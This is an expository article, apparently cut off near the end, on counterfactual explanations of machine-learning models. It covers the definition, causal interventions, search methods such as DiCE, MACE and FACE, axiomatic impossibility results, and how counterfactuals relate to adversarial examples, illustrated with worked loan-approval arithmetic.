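# Counterfactual explanations of machine-learning models and causal interventions

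## The question a counterfactual explanation answers

A counterfactual explanation describes how a model's input would have had to differ for its output to change in a specified way. In the usual example, a bank refuses an applicant a loan because their annual income is £30,000, but would have offered the loan if their income had been £45,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) gave this example in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, an article on European data-protection law. Many later papers start from their definition.

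A model is a function that a computer has fitted to past data. It takes in a list of values, called features, that describe a case, and returns a score or a label. A model that returns one of a fixed set of labels, such as "approve" and "refuse", is a classifier, and its decision boundary is where the label changes in the space of possible inputs. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, give the example of Alice, who wants a mortgage. Her features are income, credit score, education and age, and a counterfactual explanation is a small change to them that puts her on the other side of the boundary. For a program that plays a game, the input is the state of the game, the output is a move, and the policy is the rule for choosing a move in each state. One can also ask how the state would have had to differ for the program to choose another move.

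Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation in two parts. The first is that the model returned score p because the variables V had the values (v₁, v₂, …). The second is that if V had instead had the values (v₁′, v₂′, …), and all other variables had stayed constant, the model would have returned score p′. The condition on the other variables matters because it makes the supposition a change to the model's input. Some features take new values while the rest stay the same, whether or not they would have done so in reality.

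Wachter and colleagues draw on the theory of knowledge to argue that such a statement counts as an explanation. If someone would not believe p if q were false, then q explains the belief, even if q has nothing to do with p. For example, a person may trust a colleague because the colleague is a Capricorn. The star sign explains the trust, though it is not evidence of trustworthiness. Similarly, the £45,000 figure shows how the bank's model depends on the entries in a file, but it does not show whether income has much to do with repaying loans.

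The idea is a little older than the article that popularized it. *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) traces it to Martens's own 2014 work with Foster Provost on a model that labelled websites as adult content. In that work, an explanation was a set of words whose removal would have changed the site's label.

### What the explanation is for

Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations that people affected by a decision could use. They say an explanation should help people understand why they got that decision, contest it, and learn what to change to get a different result in future.

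They argue that none of these requires explaining the model's inner workings, which would be hard anyway. Even their tiny test network, which predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, has 941 weights, while its counterfactuals are short sentences. These counterfactuals also show how an explanation can supply grounds for a complaint. For both of the Black students among the article's five cases, the change that would have produced an average predicted score included changing the student's race to white, so the prediction depended on race. But an explanation that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant, because it picks out only some of the features on which the output depends.

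On the third aim, Verma and colleagues point out that the promise to Alice holds only if the bank is still using the same classifier when she comes back.

In 2017 Wachter and colleagues argued that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation contained no binding right to an explanation of an individual decision, but proposed that companies give counterfactuals anyway. The law has since moved somewhat towards their proposal. A&O Shearman's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* dates the ruling in CK v Dun & Bradstreet to 27 February 2025. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that handing over an algorithm is not enough, and that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result. "Could be appropriate" falls well short of a duty to supply counterfactuals. According to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects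 are entitled to explanations*, the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, which matches two aims of counterfactual explanations.

### An applicant with two features

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, use a case small enough to work out by hand. An applicant has a salary of 75,000 dollars and a bank balance of 25,000. The model computes

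score = salary + 5 × balance = 75,000 + 125,000 = 200,000

and approves the loan at 225,000 or more. The applicant is 25,000 short. A salary of 100,000 would close the gap if the balance stayed at 25,000, and so would a balance of 30,000 if the salary stayed at 75,000. Many mixtures would do as well, for instance 80,000 and 29,000. Which of them is nearest depends on how one measures distance.

Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, describe the applicant's question as "why not?" rather than "why?" and distinguish two forms of answer. A sufficient reason is a change that would have produced another decision. A necessary reason is a part of the actual input without which the decision would have been different, whatever replaced it. Their toy classifier recommends a trip to the beach on every hot day and on no other, so on a hot day the heat is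 a necessary reason for the beach. The loan applicant's refusal has no necessary reason, because a salary of 80,000, a balance of 26,000, or both together would still have led to refusal. It has only sufficient reasons, the form that nearly all existing methods look for by Amgoud and Cooper's classification.

Whether a change is sufficient depends on the rest of the file. A salary of 100,000 is enough with 25,000 in the bank, but with 20,000 the score is 200,000 and the applicant is refused again. The salary would have to reach 225,000 to be enough at any balance from zero upwards. Amgoud and Cooper state this stronger requirement as a separate axiom, and the definition in Wachter and colleagues does not impose it.

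### Closest possible worlds

Philosophers studied counterfactual sentences long before anyone applied them to software. On David Lewis's 1973 account, "if A were the case, B would be the case" is true, roughly, when B holds in the closest possible world in which A holds, where a possible world is a complete way things might have been. To judge whether a salary of 100,000 would have brought approval, we ignore worlds in which the bank has also gone bankrupt and consider those that differ least from ours. It is less clear whether a world in which the applicant earned more but saved no more is closer than one in which savings grew with salary. Lewis did not mean ordinary overall resemblance by closeness, and Wachter and colleagues remark that philosophers have debated the right measure for decades without agreeing on one. They still borrow the phrase "closest possible world" from Lewis, but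 they reverse his search. Lewis starts from A and asks whether B follows, whereas a counterfactual explanation starts from the wanted B, approval, and looks for the closest A that yields it. Shmueli and colleagues use the same distinction to separate causal inference, which estimates the THEN part of a counterfactual, from work on explaining models, which searches for the IF part.

### Equations and interventions

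The computer scientist Judea Pearl settles what to hold fixed by writing down what causes what. The result is a structural causal model. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, list its parts: background variables that come from outside the model, variables inside it, one function for each inside variable that gives its value from its direct causes and its background term, and a probability distribution over the background variables. Karimi and colleagues suppose that people in the applicant's position save 30 per cent of their salary. That gives

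salary := U₁

balance := 0.3 × salary + U₂

score := salary + 5 × balance

The sign ":=" means that salary affects the savings balance, but not the reverse. U₂ stands for everything else that affects the balance, and for this applicant it must be 25,000 − 22,500 = 2,500.

An intervention, written do(X = x) in Pearl's notation, sets a variable from outside by replacing the equation for X with X := x and leaving the other equations unchanged. Under do(salary = 100,000), the balance becomes 30,000 + 2,500 = 32,500 and the score becomes 262,500. The input change to the same salary gave 225,000 because it held the balance at 25,000. Under do(balance = 30,000), the salary stays at 75,000 and the score is 225,000, the same as with the input change. In this example, the two operations give different scores only when the changed feature affects another feature.

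Wachter and colleagues concede that treating the variables as independent is naive, but they defend it on two grounds. The first is that accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to a lay audience. The second is that one important use of a counterfactual is to help people find errors in their data. The second ground is sound for that use. If a clerk typed 75,000 where the payslip read 100,000, correcting the entry doesn't change the balance, so it is right to change only the income input. But this doesn't help an applicant who is thinking of asking for a raise, because a raise could also change the balance.

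### Seeing, doing, imagining

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts questions about causes into three levels, each with its own notation.

| Level | Activity | Expression | A loan question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Seeing | P(y given x) | Of the applicants on record with a salary of 100,000, what share does the bank approve? |
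| Intervention | Doing | P(y given do(x)) | If employers raised every applicant's salary to 100,000, what share would the bank approve? |
| Counterfactual | Imagining | P(yₓ given x′, y′) | The bank refused this applicant on 75,000. Would it have approved the loan had the salary been 100,000? |

Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Records alone are not enough to predict what an intervention would do, and in an example from Bareinboim and colleagues they favour the worse treatment. Physicians give treatment 1 to the youngest 80 per cent of their patients and treatment 0 to the oldest 20 per cent. Recovery depends on age as well as on the drug. The youngest 40 per cent of people would recover on treatment 0, and a smaller share, say the youngest 20 per cent, would recover on treatment 1. In the clinic's records, a quarter of the patients on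 treatment 1 recover, while nobody on treatment 0 does because all of them are old. Yet treatment 0 would cure 40 per cent of people if everyone received it, compared with 20 per cent for treatment 1. Loan records can mislead in the same way if older applicants tend to earn more and have also had longer to save.

The step from doing to imagining is harder still. As Pearl notes, nobody can re-run a trial on the people who took the drug to see how they would have fared without it. An experiment that raised salaries at random would show how many applicants end up above the bank's threshold. Under the equations given here, those are the people whose U₂ is at least −5,000. Finding out whether this applicant is among them requires the equations. One works out the background terms from what actually happened (U₂ = 2,500), replaces the equation for salary, and computes the rest. The applicant's score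 comes to 262,500, which is above the threshold. This is an interventional counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened in this same case if someone had set a variable from outside.

This difficulty does not arise with the model itself. We can observe only one outcome for a person, who either received the raise or did not, but anyone with access to a fixed, deterministic classifier can enter a second set of features and read the second output. Shmueli and colleagues list a given model with reproducible outputs among the assumptions of counterfactual explanation. The certainty applies only to the model, and they stress that the correlations it learned from its training data need not match the causes in the world.

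What one changes therefore matters. One can change the model's input, by entering 30,000 instead of 25,000 and running the model again. One can change what is true in the world, where a raise also increases savings and somebody has to know, or assume, by how much. With a program that plays a game, one can change the game by restoring an earlier position, forcing a different move or altering a rule, and then let it run on. The game's own code, not an estimated equation, then determines the consequences. If the model is a neural network, one can also leave its input alone and overwrite some of the numbers it computes between input and output.

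## Searching for the nearest input with a different output

For the loan applicant with a $75,000 salary and a $25,000 balance, a line of algebra is enough to find the changes that would bring approval. This doesn't work for a neural network, but Wachter and colleagues point out that the tools used to train a network can also search for such changes. Training holds past cases fixed and adjusts the network's weights until its outputs match the known answers. To find a counterfactual, one adjusts the input instead and keeps the weights fixed.

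### A gap and a distance

Wachter and colleagues look for the changed input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ:  λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the actual input, x′ is the changed input, f(x′) is the model's output on x′, y′ is the requested output, and d measures distance. The squared gap between f(x′) and y′ represents validity, which means that the changed input produces the requested output. The distance between x and x′ represents proximity. The weight λ sets how much the gap counts relative to the distance.

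Maximizing over λ requires the output to match the target exactly. If any gap remains, raising λ increases the sum without limit, so the minimum is at the nearest input with no gap. In practice, the program solves for x′ at a modest λ, then raises λ and solves again until the output is close enough to the target.

Suppose that only the applicant's balance can change and that every 5,000 dollars counts as one unit of distance. With the balance and score in thousands, a rise of Δ gives a score of 200 + 5Δ against a target of 225, so the method minimizes λ(5Δ − 25)² + Δ/5. The minimum is at Δ = 5 − 0.004/λ. At λ = 0.001 the best balance is 26,000, for a score of 205,000. At λ = 0.01 it is 29,600, for a score of 223,000, and at λ = 1 it is 29,996, for a score of 224,980. When λ is below 0.0008, the best choice is to leave the balance unchanged. The score approaches 225,000 as λ grows but never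 reaches it, and the bank would still refuse an applicant with 224,980. Anyone who uses the method for a yes-or-no decision should therefore aim slightly past the boundary or check the result with the model before reporting it.

Wachter and colleagues use Adam, a standard optimizer for training networks. It uses the gradient to find small changes to the input that lower the sum. The method therefore needs a model that has useful gradients and an owner who gives access to them. A decision tree has no useful gradients because its output stays constant and then jumps. The search can also stop at a local minimum, where the sum is lower than at nearby inputs but higher than at some input further away. Wachter and colleagues run the search several times from random starting values and keep the best result. The other minima can serve as additional explanations.

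### Scaling the features

Distance between two applicants means little until someone decides how many dollars of salary count as much as a dollar in the bank. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each feature's change by its median absolute deviation (MAD) and adding up the results:

MADₖ = median of |Xₖ − median(Xₖ)|

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The MAD of feature k is the median distance of its values from their median. Take five applicants who earn 40,000, 55,000, 75,000, 95,000 and 115,000. The median is 75,000, the distances from it are 35,000, 20,000, 0, 20,000 and 40,000, and their median is 20,000. If the last applicant earned 400,000 instead, the MAD would still be 20,000, while the standard deviation would rise from about 27,000 to about 135,000. One reason for choosing the MAD is this resistance to outliers. Another is that it allows a feature that varies a lot from person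 to person to change a lot in the explanation too.

Suppose the MAD is 20,000 for salaries and 5,000 for balances. The applicant needs either 25,000 more in salary, a distance of 25,000/20,000 = 1.25, or 5,000 more in the bank, a distance of 1.0, so the explanation is the higher balance. If salaries had a MAD of 30,000, the distances would be 0.83 and 1.0, and the explanation would be the higher salary. The explanation changes because the other people in the data are different, even though the applicant and the bank's model are the same.

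The formula adds up absolute changes (the L1 norm, or Manhattan distance) because this tends to leave most features unchanged. Each extra dollar of change in a feature adds the same amount to the distance, so the search changes only the feature that closes the gap with the least added distance. With squared changes, the first part of any change adds little distance and the last part adds more, so spreading the change across features gives a smaller total. With MADs of 20,000 and 5,000, the nearest approved input under the squared distance has a salary of about 84,760 and a balance of about 28,050, which is harder to put in a sentence than "a balance of 30,000".

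Dividing by a feature's median absolute deviation (MAD) fails when more than half of the records share one value of that feature, as is common with yes-or-no entries, because the MAD is then zero. Such features need another scale.

### What the law-school data showed

Wachter and colleagues tested three distance measures on their neural network, which predicts law students' first-year grades. For each of five students, they asked what would have to change for the predicted score to be 0, the average. Two of the five had above-average predicted scores, so for them the changes lower the prediction.

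The first run, with plain squared distance, treated race as a number. The data code it as 0 for white and 1 for Black, but the search returned values such as 0.3, 0.9 and −1.0. The fix was to run the search twice, with race held at 0 and then at 1, and keep the closer result. The number of runs grows quickly if a model has many such features. The table shows the results for three of the students after this fix. GPA is the grade average before law school, usually between 0 and 4 in the United States, and LSAT is the entrance exam.

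| Actual record | Squared distance, unscaled | Squared distance, scaled | Absolute distance, divided by MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPA 3.7, LSAT 48.0, white | GPA −1.6, LSAT 45.9 | GPA 3.5, LSAT 33.1 | GPA 3.7, LSAT 32.4 |
| GPA 3.3, LSAT 28.0, Black | GPA 5.3, LSAT 28.9, white | GPA 3.4, LSAT 33.4, white | GPA 3.3, LSAT 33.5, white |
| GPA 2.7, LSAT 18.3, white | GPA 8.4, LSAT 20.6 | GPA 2.9, LSAT 34.1 | GPA 2.7, LSAT 34.9 |

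Without scaling, a change of one grade point adds as much to the distance as a change of one exam point, although exam scores spread over a much wider range. The search therefore changes the grades to values that no student could have. Scaling by the standard deviation brings the grades back into range. (The formula in the article divides the squared change by the standard deviation rather than by its square, so the result still depends somewhat on the units.) With the MAD distance, the grade average does not change for any of the five students.

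All three columns describe the same network, and each set of changes answers the question the experimenters asked. The first would lead a reader to think that the prediction depends on grades, and the last that it depends on the exam. The distance function determines which set of changes the search returns.

A second test used a network that predicts diabetes risk from eight measurements of women of Pima heritage. In this test, Wachter and colleagues also kept every feature within its range in the training data. The explanations were short, such as that one woman would have had a risk score of 0.51 if her serum insulin level had been 154.3. Another woman needed changes to both glucose and insulin.

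### Proofs that nothing nearer exists

A gradient search does not guarantee that it has found the nearest input. For linear models, *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2019) provides this guarantee through integer programming, a form of optimization in which some unknowns must be whole numbers and both the constraints and the quantity being minimized are linear. The method lists the permitted changes to each feature, including "no change", and gives each one a variable that is 1 if the program picks it and 0 otherwise. The constraints require exactly one choice per feature and a total score on the desired side of the decision boundary. A solver rules out whole groups of combinations at a time until it proves either that it has found the change that is smallest by the chosen measure or that no permitted change works.

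Suppose the applicant's salary can rise only in steps of 5,000 dollars and the balance only in steps of 2,000, with MADs of 20,000 and 5,000 as before. Changing the balance alone now takes three steps, or 6,000 dollars, a distance of 1.2. Changing the salary alone gives a distance of 1.25. The optimum is one salary step and two balance steps, which reach 225,000 exactly at a distance of 1.05. This solution is proven optimal only among the changes that someone listed as possible.

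This method needs the model's coefficients. *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (Karimi, Barthe, Balle and Valera, 2020) extends exact search to decision trees, random forests and small neural networks. Its method, MACE, translates the model, the distance and any restrictions on the features into logical formulas. A solver then finds an input that satisfies all of them within a given distance, or reports that there is none.

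Suppose the applicant's nearest approved input is known to lie within a distance of 2. The search first checks within a distance of 1 and finds an approved input, the balance of 30,000. It then checks within 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 and finds none. After these four checks, the smallest distance must lie between 0.875 and 1. Each further check halves the interval, and the user chooses how narrow it has to become. "Model-agnostic" in the title means that many kinds of model can go through this translation. The translation requires the complete model, so an outsider who can only submit applications and see the decisions cannot use MACE.

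Confirming that a counterfactual is the nearest one can take a lot of computation. Amgoud and Cooper analyse a model that is a known logical formula over n yes-or-no features. Checking that a proposed change alters the decision takes time proportional to n, because it only requires running the model, but checking that no nearer change would also alter it is co-NP-complete. No known algorithm does this second check in reasonable time for every formula, although some of these questions are easier for particular kinds of model, such as decision trees.

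### Several answers at once

The nearest input may involve something that the person cannot change, while a slightly more distant one would be useful. Wachter and colleagues already recommended giving people several different counterfactuals, but local minima from random starts may turn out to be near-copies of each other. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, make variety part of the objective. Their method, DiCE, searches for k changed inputs c₁, …, cₖ together and minimizes

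(1/k) Σ loss(f(cᵢ), y′) + (λ₁/k) Σ d(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ · det(K), where Kᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + d(cᵢ, cⱼ))

The loss penalizes an input that is on the wrong side of the boundary or only just across it, and falls to zero once the input is far enough across. The distance term keeps all k inputs near the original. K is a matrix of similarities between these k inputs, with entries of 1 for identical inputs and smaller values for pairs that are further apart. Its determinant is zero if two of the inputs are identical and approaches 1 as all of them move apart.

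For two answers, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + d)², where d is the distance between them. With MADs of 20,000 for salary and 5,000 for balance, the applicant's two simple options, a salary of 100,000 or a balance of 30,000, are 1.25 + 1.0 = 2.25 apart, and the determinant is about 0.91. Two options with balances of 30,000 and 30,500 are only 0.1 apart, and the determinant is about 0.17. The weight λ₂ sets how much extra distance from the applicant is acceptable for a given gain in variety.

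The original DiCE follows gradients. *Class-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Counterfactual Explanation Generation* (Saleem, Raza and Williams, 2026) notes that this makes DiCE less effective for models that have no gradients or whose owners do not disclose them.

### Staying where the data are

None of these objectives, as written, accounts for whether anyone like the changed applicant exists. Assessing plausibility, which is how well the changed input fits the kind of cases that occur in the data, requires some reference to the data. A direct way to get a plausible input is to find the nearest real record with the other label and copy its values into the original record until the decision flips. NICE, which Brughmans and colleagues published in 2024, refines this method and works with any model that returns predictions.

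Suppose the nearest approved applicant on file has a salary of 78,000 and a balance of 31,000. Copying only the balance gives a score of 75,000 + 155,000 = 230,000, which is enough for approval, so the explanation is "a balance of 31,000". A balance of 30,000 would have been enough, but that value is not on file. Saleem and colleagues make the general objection that relying on the nearest record with the other label restricts the search and can miss better explanations elsewhere.

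Poyiadzi and colleagues (2020), in *FACE: Feasible and Actionable Counterfactual Explanations*, also require that the path from the original input to the changed one pass through regions with many records. They treat the records as points in a network and link those that are close together. A link has a higher weight if it is long or crosses a region with few records. Dijkstra's algorithm, the usual method for finding shortest routes, then finds the route with the lowest total weight from the applicant to a record that the model approves with sufficient confidence and that has enough neighbours. The method therefore chooses a more distant record over one just across the boundary if the only route to the nearer record crosses empty space.

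FACE needs only the model's predictions and a good collection of records. Its answer is an existing record, so it cannot describe an impossible person, but it could reveal a real applicant's details to a stranger. A lender would have to consider that risk before using it. The records cover people at one time, so a route through many similar people is not evidence that any one of them ever moved along it. The method assumes the steps between them.

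### Images

Feature-by-feature distances between inputs stop being useful when the features are pixels. Nearly every combination of pixel values looks like noise, and a search for the smallest change that alters the output finds one that people can barely see. Researchers use such searches to construct adversarial examples, which are inputs that fool a classifier. Wachter and colleagues concluded in 2017 that counterfactuals for images would not be reliable until someone could describe the space of realistic images.

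Later methods leave that description to a generative model, a network that has learned to produce images like those in a training set. An autoencoder is a simple example. Its encoder E compresses an image into a short list of numbers, the latent code, and its decoder G turns a code back into an image. The search then runs over codes instead of pixels:

min over z′:  loss(f(G(z′)), y′) + λ · d(z, z′), where z = E(x)

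The program starts from the code of the actual image, decodes it, and runs the classifier on the result. It then computes the gradient back through the classifier and the decoder to the code, adjusts the code, and repeats. Because the decoder has only learned to produce images like those in its training set, a small change to the code tends to alter something recognizable, such as the shape of a mouth, whereas the same search over pixels would add speckle. Latent search also exists for tabular data. Saleem and colleagues list TABCF, a 2024 method that learns the code with a transformer, the architecture behind language models.

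The usual version needs gradients from the classifier, and every version needs a trained generative model. *Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, a review of these methods, lists meaningful modifications as a requirement alongside proximity and validity, and a good decoder helps with that. But the decoder also adds its own errors and biases to the explanation. It rarely reproduces even an unchanged image exactly, so part of the difference between the original and the new image may have nothing to do with the classifier. And if most smiling people in its training photographs wear make-up, a step towards a smile may add make-up too, whether or not the classifier responds to it. A fair comparison is therefore between the new image and the decoded version of the original, with a separate check of which visible differences affect the classifier's output.

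### Learning the search once

Most of these methods solve a new problem for every applicant. Newer methods train a program to search, which takes longer at the start but makes each later explanation quick. Saleem and colleagues use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring a reward. The program receives the applicant's feature values and the model's current prediction, but does not use the model's inner workings. At each step it raises or lowers one feature by a fixed amount, and the attempt ends when the label flips or it reaches the step limit. The program earns 10 points for a flip, less a penalty for each changed feature and another for distance. It loses one point if it runs out of steps.

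The method's innovation is to give the program the predicted label. On seven datasets, it learned faster and produced significantly more valid counterfactuals than an otherwise identical method without the label. This makes sense because the same program serves people on both sides of the decision boundary. Near the boundary, a refused applicant and an approved one can look almost alike, but the refused applicant needs a higher balance to flip the decision and the approved one needs a lower balance.

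A trained searcher offers no proof that its answer is the nearest, and it can fail to find an answer that exists. In the searcher's reward, Saleem and colleagues use cosine distance, which measures the angle between two vectors and ignores their magnitudes. If an applicant's scaled features all go from 0.2 to 0.8, the cosine distance is zero. The penalty for the number of changed features partly compensates for this, but it doesn't depend on how far each feature moved.

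Access to the model often decides which of these methods is available at all:

| Method | What it adds | What it needs from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | A general search that favours few changes | Gradients |
| Ustun, Spangher and Liu | A proven optimum among listed changes | The coefficients of a linear model |
| MACE | A distance within a chosen margin of the smallest | The complete model, in logical form |
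| DiCE | Several different answers | Gradients |
| NICE | Values from a real case | Predictions, plus records |
| FACE | A route through well-populated regions | Predictions, plus records |
| Latent-space search | Realistic images | Usually gradients, plus a generative model |
| Saleem and colleagues | A search procedure that it can reuse | Predictions, many of them during training |

### More wishes than one answer can meet

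Researchers want counterfactual explanations to have several properties beyond validity, proximity and plausibility. Sparsity means that few features change, and actionability means that the person could change them. Diversity means that several answers differ from each other, and stability means that similar people get similar explanations. Amgoud and Cooper also list respect for known causal relations, fairness (an explanation leaves protected features unchanged) and discriminative power. This last requirement, that an explanation help people see why the outcome would differ, is sensible but vague. Developers want explanations to be generated quickly as well.

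Some of these desired properties can be measured in several ways. Plausibility, for example, can be measured by the distance to the nearest few records, or by how badly an autoencoder trained on the data reconstructs the changed input. The properties can also conflict. A second counterfactual that differs from the nearest one usually lies further from the original input, and changing only one feature can produce a combination of values that hardly anyone has. In *Multi-Objective Counterfactual Explanations*, Dandl, Molnar, Binder and Bischl (2020) return a set of counterfactuals instead of settling such conflicts with fixed weights. No counterfactual in the set can be improved on one measure without getting worse on another, and someone still has to choose among them.

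### Nine axioms and five kinds of explanation

Amgoud and Cooper ask which requirements an explainer can satisfy at the same time, regardless of its algorithm. They treat an explainer as a function that takes a classifier and a case and returns a set of explanations, each a list of feature values. They then state nine axioms that such a function might satisfy.

Three are general. Success requires at least one explanation for every case. Non-Triviality excludes the empty explanation. Equivalence requires the same explanations for all cases with the same label.

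Three of the conditions apply to explanations that point to something in the actual case. Feasibility requires the explanation to be part of that case. Coreness requires it to contain only values shared by every case with the same label. Sceptical Validity requires the label to change whenever all the values in the explanation change, whatever they change to, and the rest stay the same.

The remaining three concern explanations that point to something absent. Novelty requires the explanation to contain only values that the case doesn't have. Weak Validity requires that putting these values into the case changes its label. Strong Validity requires that no case with these values has the original label.

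Amgoud and Cooper prove that seven combinations are impossible:

- Success, Non-Triviality and Coreness
- Success, Feasibility and Sceptical Validity
- Success, Novelty and Strong Validity
- Success, Non-Triviality, Feasibility and Novelty
- Success, Feasibility and Weak Validity
- Success, Non-Triviality, Equivalence and Feasibility
- Success, Non-Triviality, Equivalence and Novelty

Some of these conflicts follow from the definitions. An explanation that is part of the case (Feasibility) and shares nothing with it (Novelty) must be empty. Feasibility also conflicts with Weak Validity, because inserting values that the case already has cannot change its label.

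Other conflicts arise only with awkward classifiers, but these can be small. The classifier that recommends the beach on hot days also recommends the mountain to a climber in mild weather and to a skier in freezing weather, and the cinema in all other cases. The two mountain cases have no value in common, so no non-empty explanation can be part of both. This rules out Coreness for the mountain label, and also Equivalence together with Feasibility. Sceptical Validity fails for a reader in freezing weather, who gets the cinema, because whichever part of that case is replaced, some replacement leaves the recommendation unchanged.

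A lamp with two switches that is on when exactly one switch is up illustrates the two remaining conflicts. When both switches are down, the lamp is off. Putting the left switch up would turn it on, but "left switch up" doesn't guarantee light, because the lamp is also off when both are up. No list of switch positions that all differ from the current ones guarantees light. A single explanation also can't serve both dark cases, both switches down and both up, and contain only positions that are new to each, because every position already occurs in one of the two cases.

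All seven combinations include Success. Without it, the other axioms are trivially compatible, because an explainer that never returns anything violates none of them. In practice, the choice is between an explainer that always returns an answer and one whose answers carry a stronger guarantee.

Particular groups of axioms then pick out five types of explanation. The table applies these types to the climber in mild weather, for whom the classifier outputs "mountain". It lists only explanations with a single value.

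| Type | Axioms that define it | For the climber in mild weather | Always exists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reason | Coreness, Non-Triviality | None | No |
| Local necessary reason | Feasibility, Sceptical Validity | Mild; climbing | No |
| Global sufficient reason | Strong Validity | Hot; reading | Yes |
| Sceptical sufficient reason | Novelty, Strong Validity | Hot; reading | No |
| Credulous sufficient reason | Novelty, Weak Validity | Hot; freezing; reading; skiing | Yes |

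"Freezing" is a credulous reason because a climber in freezing weather goes to the cinema, but it is not a sceptical one because a skier in freezing weather goes to the mountain. The global and sceptical sufficient reasons are the same in this row but differ among longer explanations, where a global reason may repeat a value that the case already has. Because repetition is allowed, the complete description of any case with another label counts as a global reason, so the guarantee that one exists is less valuable than it looks.

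Amgoud and Cooper think that necessary reasons, where they exist, suit people better because they are short and cover many possible changes at once. They inferred this from research on human preferences and did not test it.

Methods that minimize a distance, including those of Wachter and colleagues and DiCE, fall under credulous sufficient reasons. Amgoud and Cooper prove that an explainer satisfies Success, Novelty and Weak Validity exactly when it ranks all lists of feature values, puts those that are new and change the label above the rest, and returns the top of the ranking. This theorem applies only loosely to DiCE, whose determinant scores a set of answers together. It also assumes an ideal explainer and finitely many feature values, while a gradient search can fail to find the top-ranked answer. Within those limits, distance-based explainers differ only in how they rank the changes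 that work, so a bank's choice of distance determines which true statements about its model the applicant receives.

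## Why the smallest change can be a poor explanation

Searching for the nearest input with a different output is also a standard way to attack a model. DeepFool, a 2016 method for fooling image classifiers, looks for the smallest change to an image that changes its label. Wachter and colleagues call the result "a counterfactual by a different name". Like other adversarial examples, the altered image reveals something true about the model but little about how the model normally makes decisions.

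### Telling an explanation from an attack

Wachter and colleagues see two differences between attacks on images and readable counterfactual explanations. The attacks tend to change very many pixels slightly, whereas a readable explanation changes a few features. The altered images also seem to lie just outside the space of real images, so the search has found a world that is close to the original but impossible.

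Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, reports that Browne and Swift reject both points. A counterfactual found with a badly chosen distance is less relevant, but it is still a counterfactual. Adversarial attacks also work in the physical world. For example, researchers have 3D-printed a turtle that a classifier labels a rifle.

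Freiesleben proposes that an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual may be classified correctly or incorrectly. If a classifier labels every image correctly, then among the images it labels 9, the one nearest to a given handwritten 3 really is a 9. The 3 therefore has a counterfactual but no adversarial example, because the classifier never misclassifies an image.

He also notes a smaller difference, in how close each must be to the original input. A counterfactual must be as close as possible while still changing the output, whereas an adversarial example can be any misclassified input with a different output within some chosen distance. An attacker can accept a larger change than necessary, and may prefer one because it is more likely to fool other models too. But unnecessary changes make an explanation misleading. Suppose the nearest approved input differs from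 the original only in having a higher salary, and another approved input has the same higher salary and a different gender. Anyone given the second input as an explanation will think that gender mattered, even if the model ignores it.

The misclassification test works well on images. Freiesleben describes a postal service whose network reads handwritten digits. In one pair of images, a change to the line at the lower left turns a 6 into a 5, which shows what the network uses to tell these digits apart. In another pair, scattered dots around a 0 lead the network to output 5, though a person still sees a 0. The dots don't explain how the network recognizes a 5, but they would help a developer who wants to find its faults.

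Searches over pixels mostly return errors like the dots. Freiesleben argues that this happens because the training images fill a tiny part of the space of possible images, and real images of different classes lie far apart. A nearby image that the network labels differently is therefore probably unlike anything in the training data, and the network is unreliable on such images. A loan file has fewer features, with simpler relations between them, so a small change is more likely to produce a file that resembles the training data.

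The test is harder to apply to loans. In Freiesleben's example, an applicant gets a loan by entering two more pets than she has, which the bank is unlikely to check. But an honest applicant who did own that many pets could submit the same form and would get the same decision. Whether approval is an error depends on whether the applicant will repay, which the form doesn't show. The applicant who needs a balance of 30,000 dollars raises the same problem. Approval may be right if they saved the extra 5,000, but if a friend lent it to them for a week, the bank faces the same risk as before. The input is identical in both cases. Freiesleben accepts that some inputs have no true label, and by his definition these can never be adversarial examples. His criterion separates the two concepts, but it doesn't give a lender a practical way to tell them apart.

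*Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which popular methods for generating counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are equivalent, so the choice of algorithm doesn't settle which of the two a result is. The paper also derives upper bounds on the distance between the two methods' answers and checks them on several real datasets.

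### Counterfactuals without a training case behind them

The smallest change may also cross a part of the decision boundary that the model didn't learn from any data. In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a training case that the model labels correctly, and the model's output stays the same along that path.

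Suppose a bank's model refuses nearly everyone with a balance below 30,000 but approves a small pocket of cases around a salary of 75,000 and a balance of 26,000. If no approved applicant in the training data falls within the pocket, every path from it to a real approved applicant crosses a region of refusals. "A balance of 26,000" would be a valid and very close counterfactual, but it would reflect an accident of training.

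Someone with access only to a model's predictions cannot check every point on a path. Laugel and colleagues replace the path with a chain of points that all have the same label, each within a small distance ε of the next. To examine one case, they sample many points around it, out to the distance of the nearest correctly labelled training case of another class. They group the points with the other label into chains and check which chains reach a training case. If some do not, they widen the area and try again.

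They then ran three published search methods (HCLS, Growing Spheres and LORE) on the most at-risk cases, where at least a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified.

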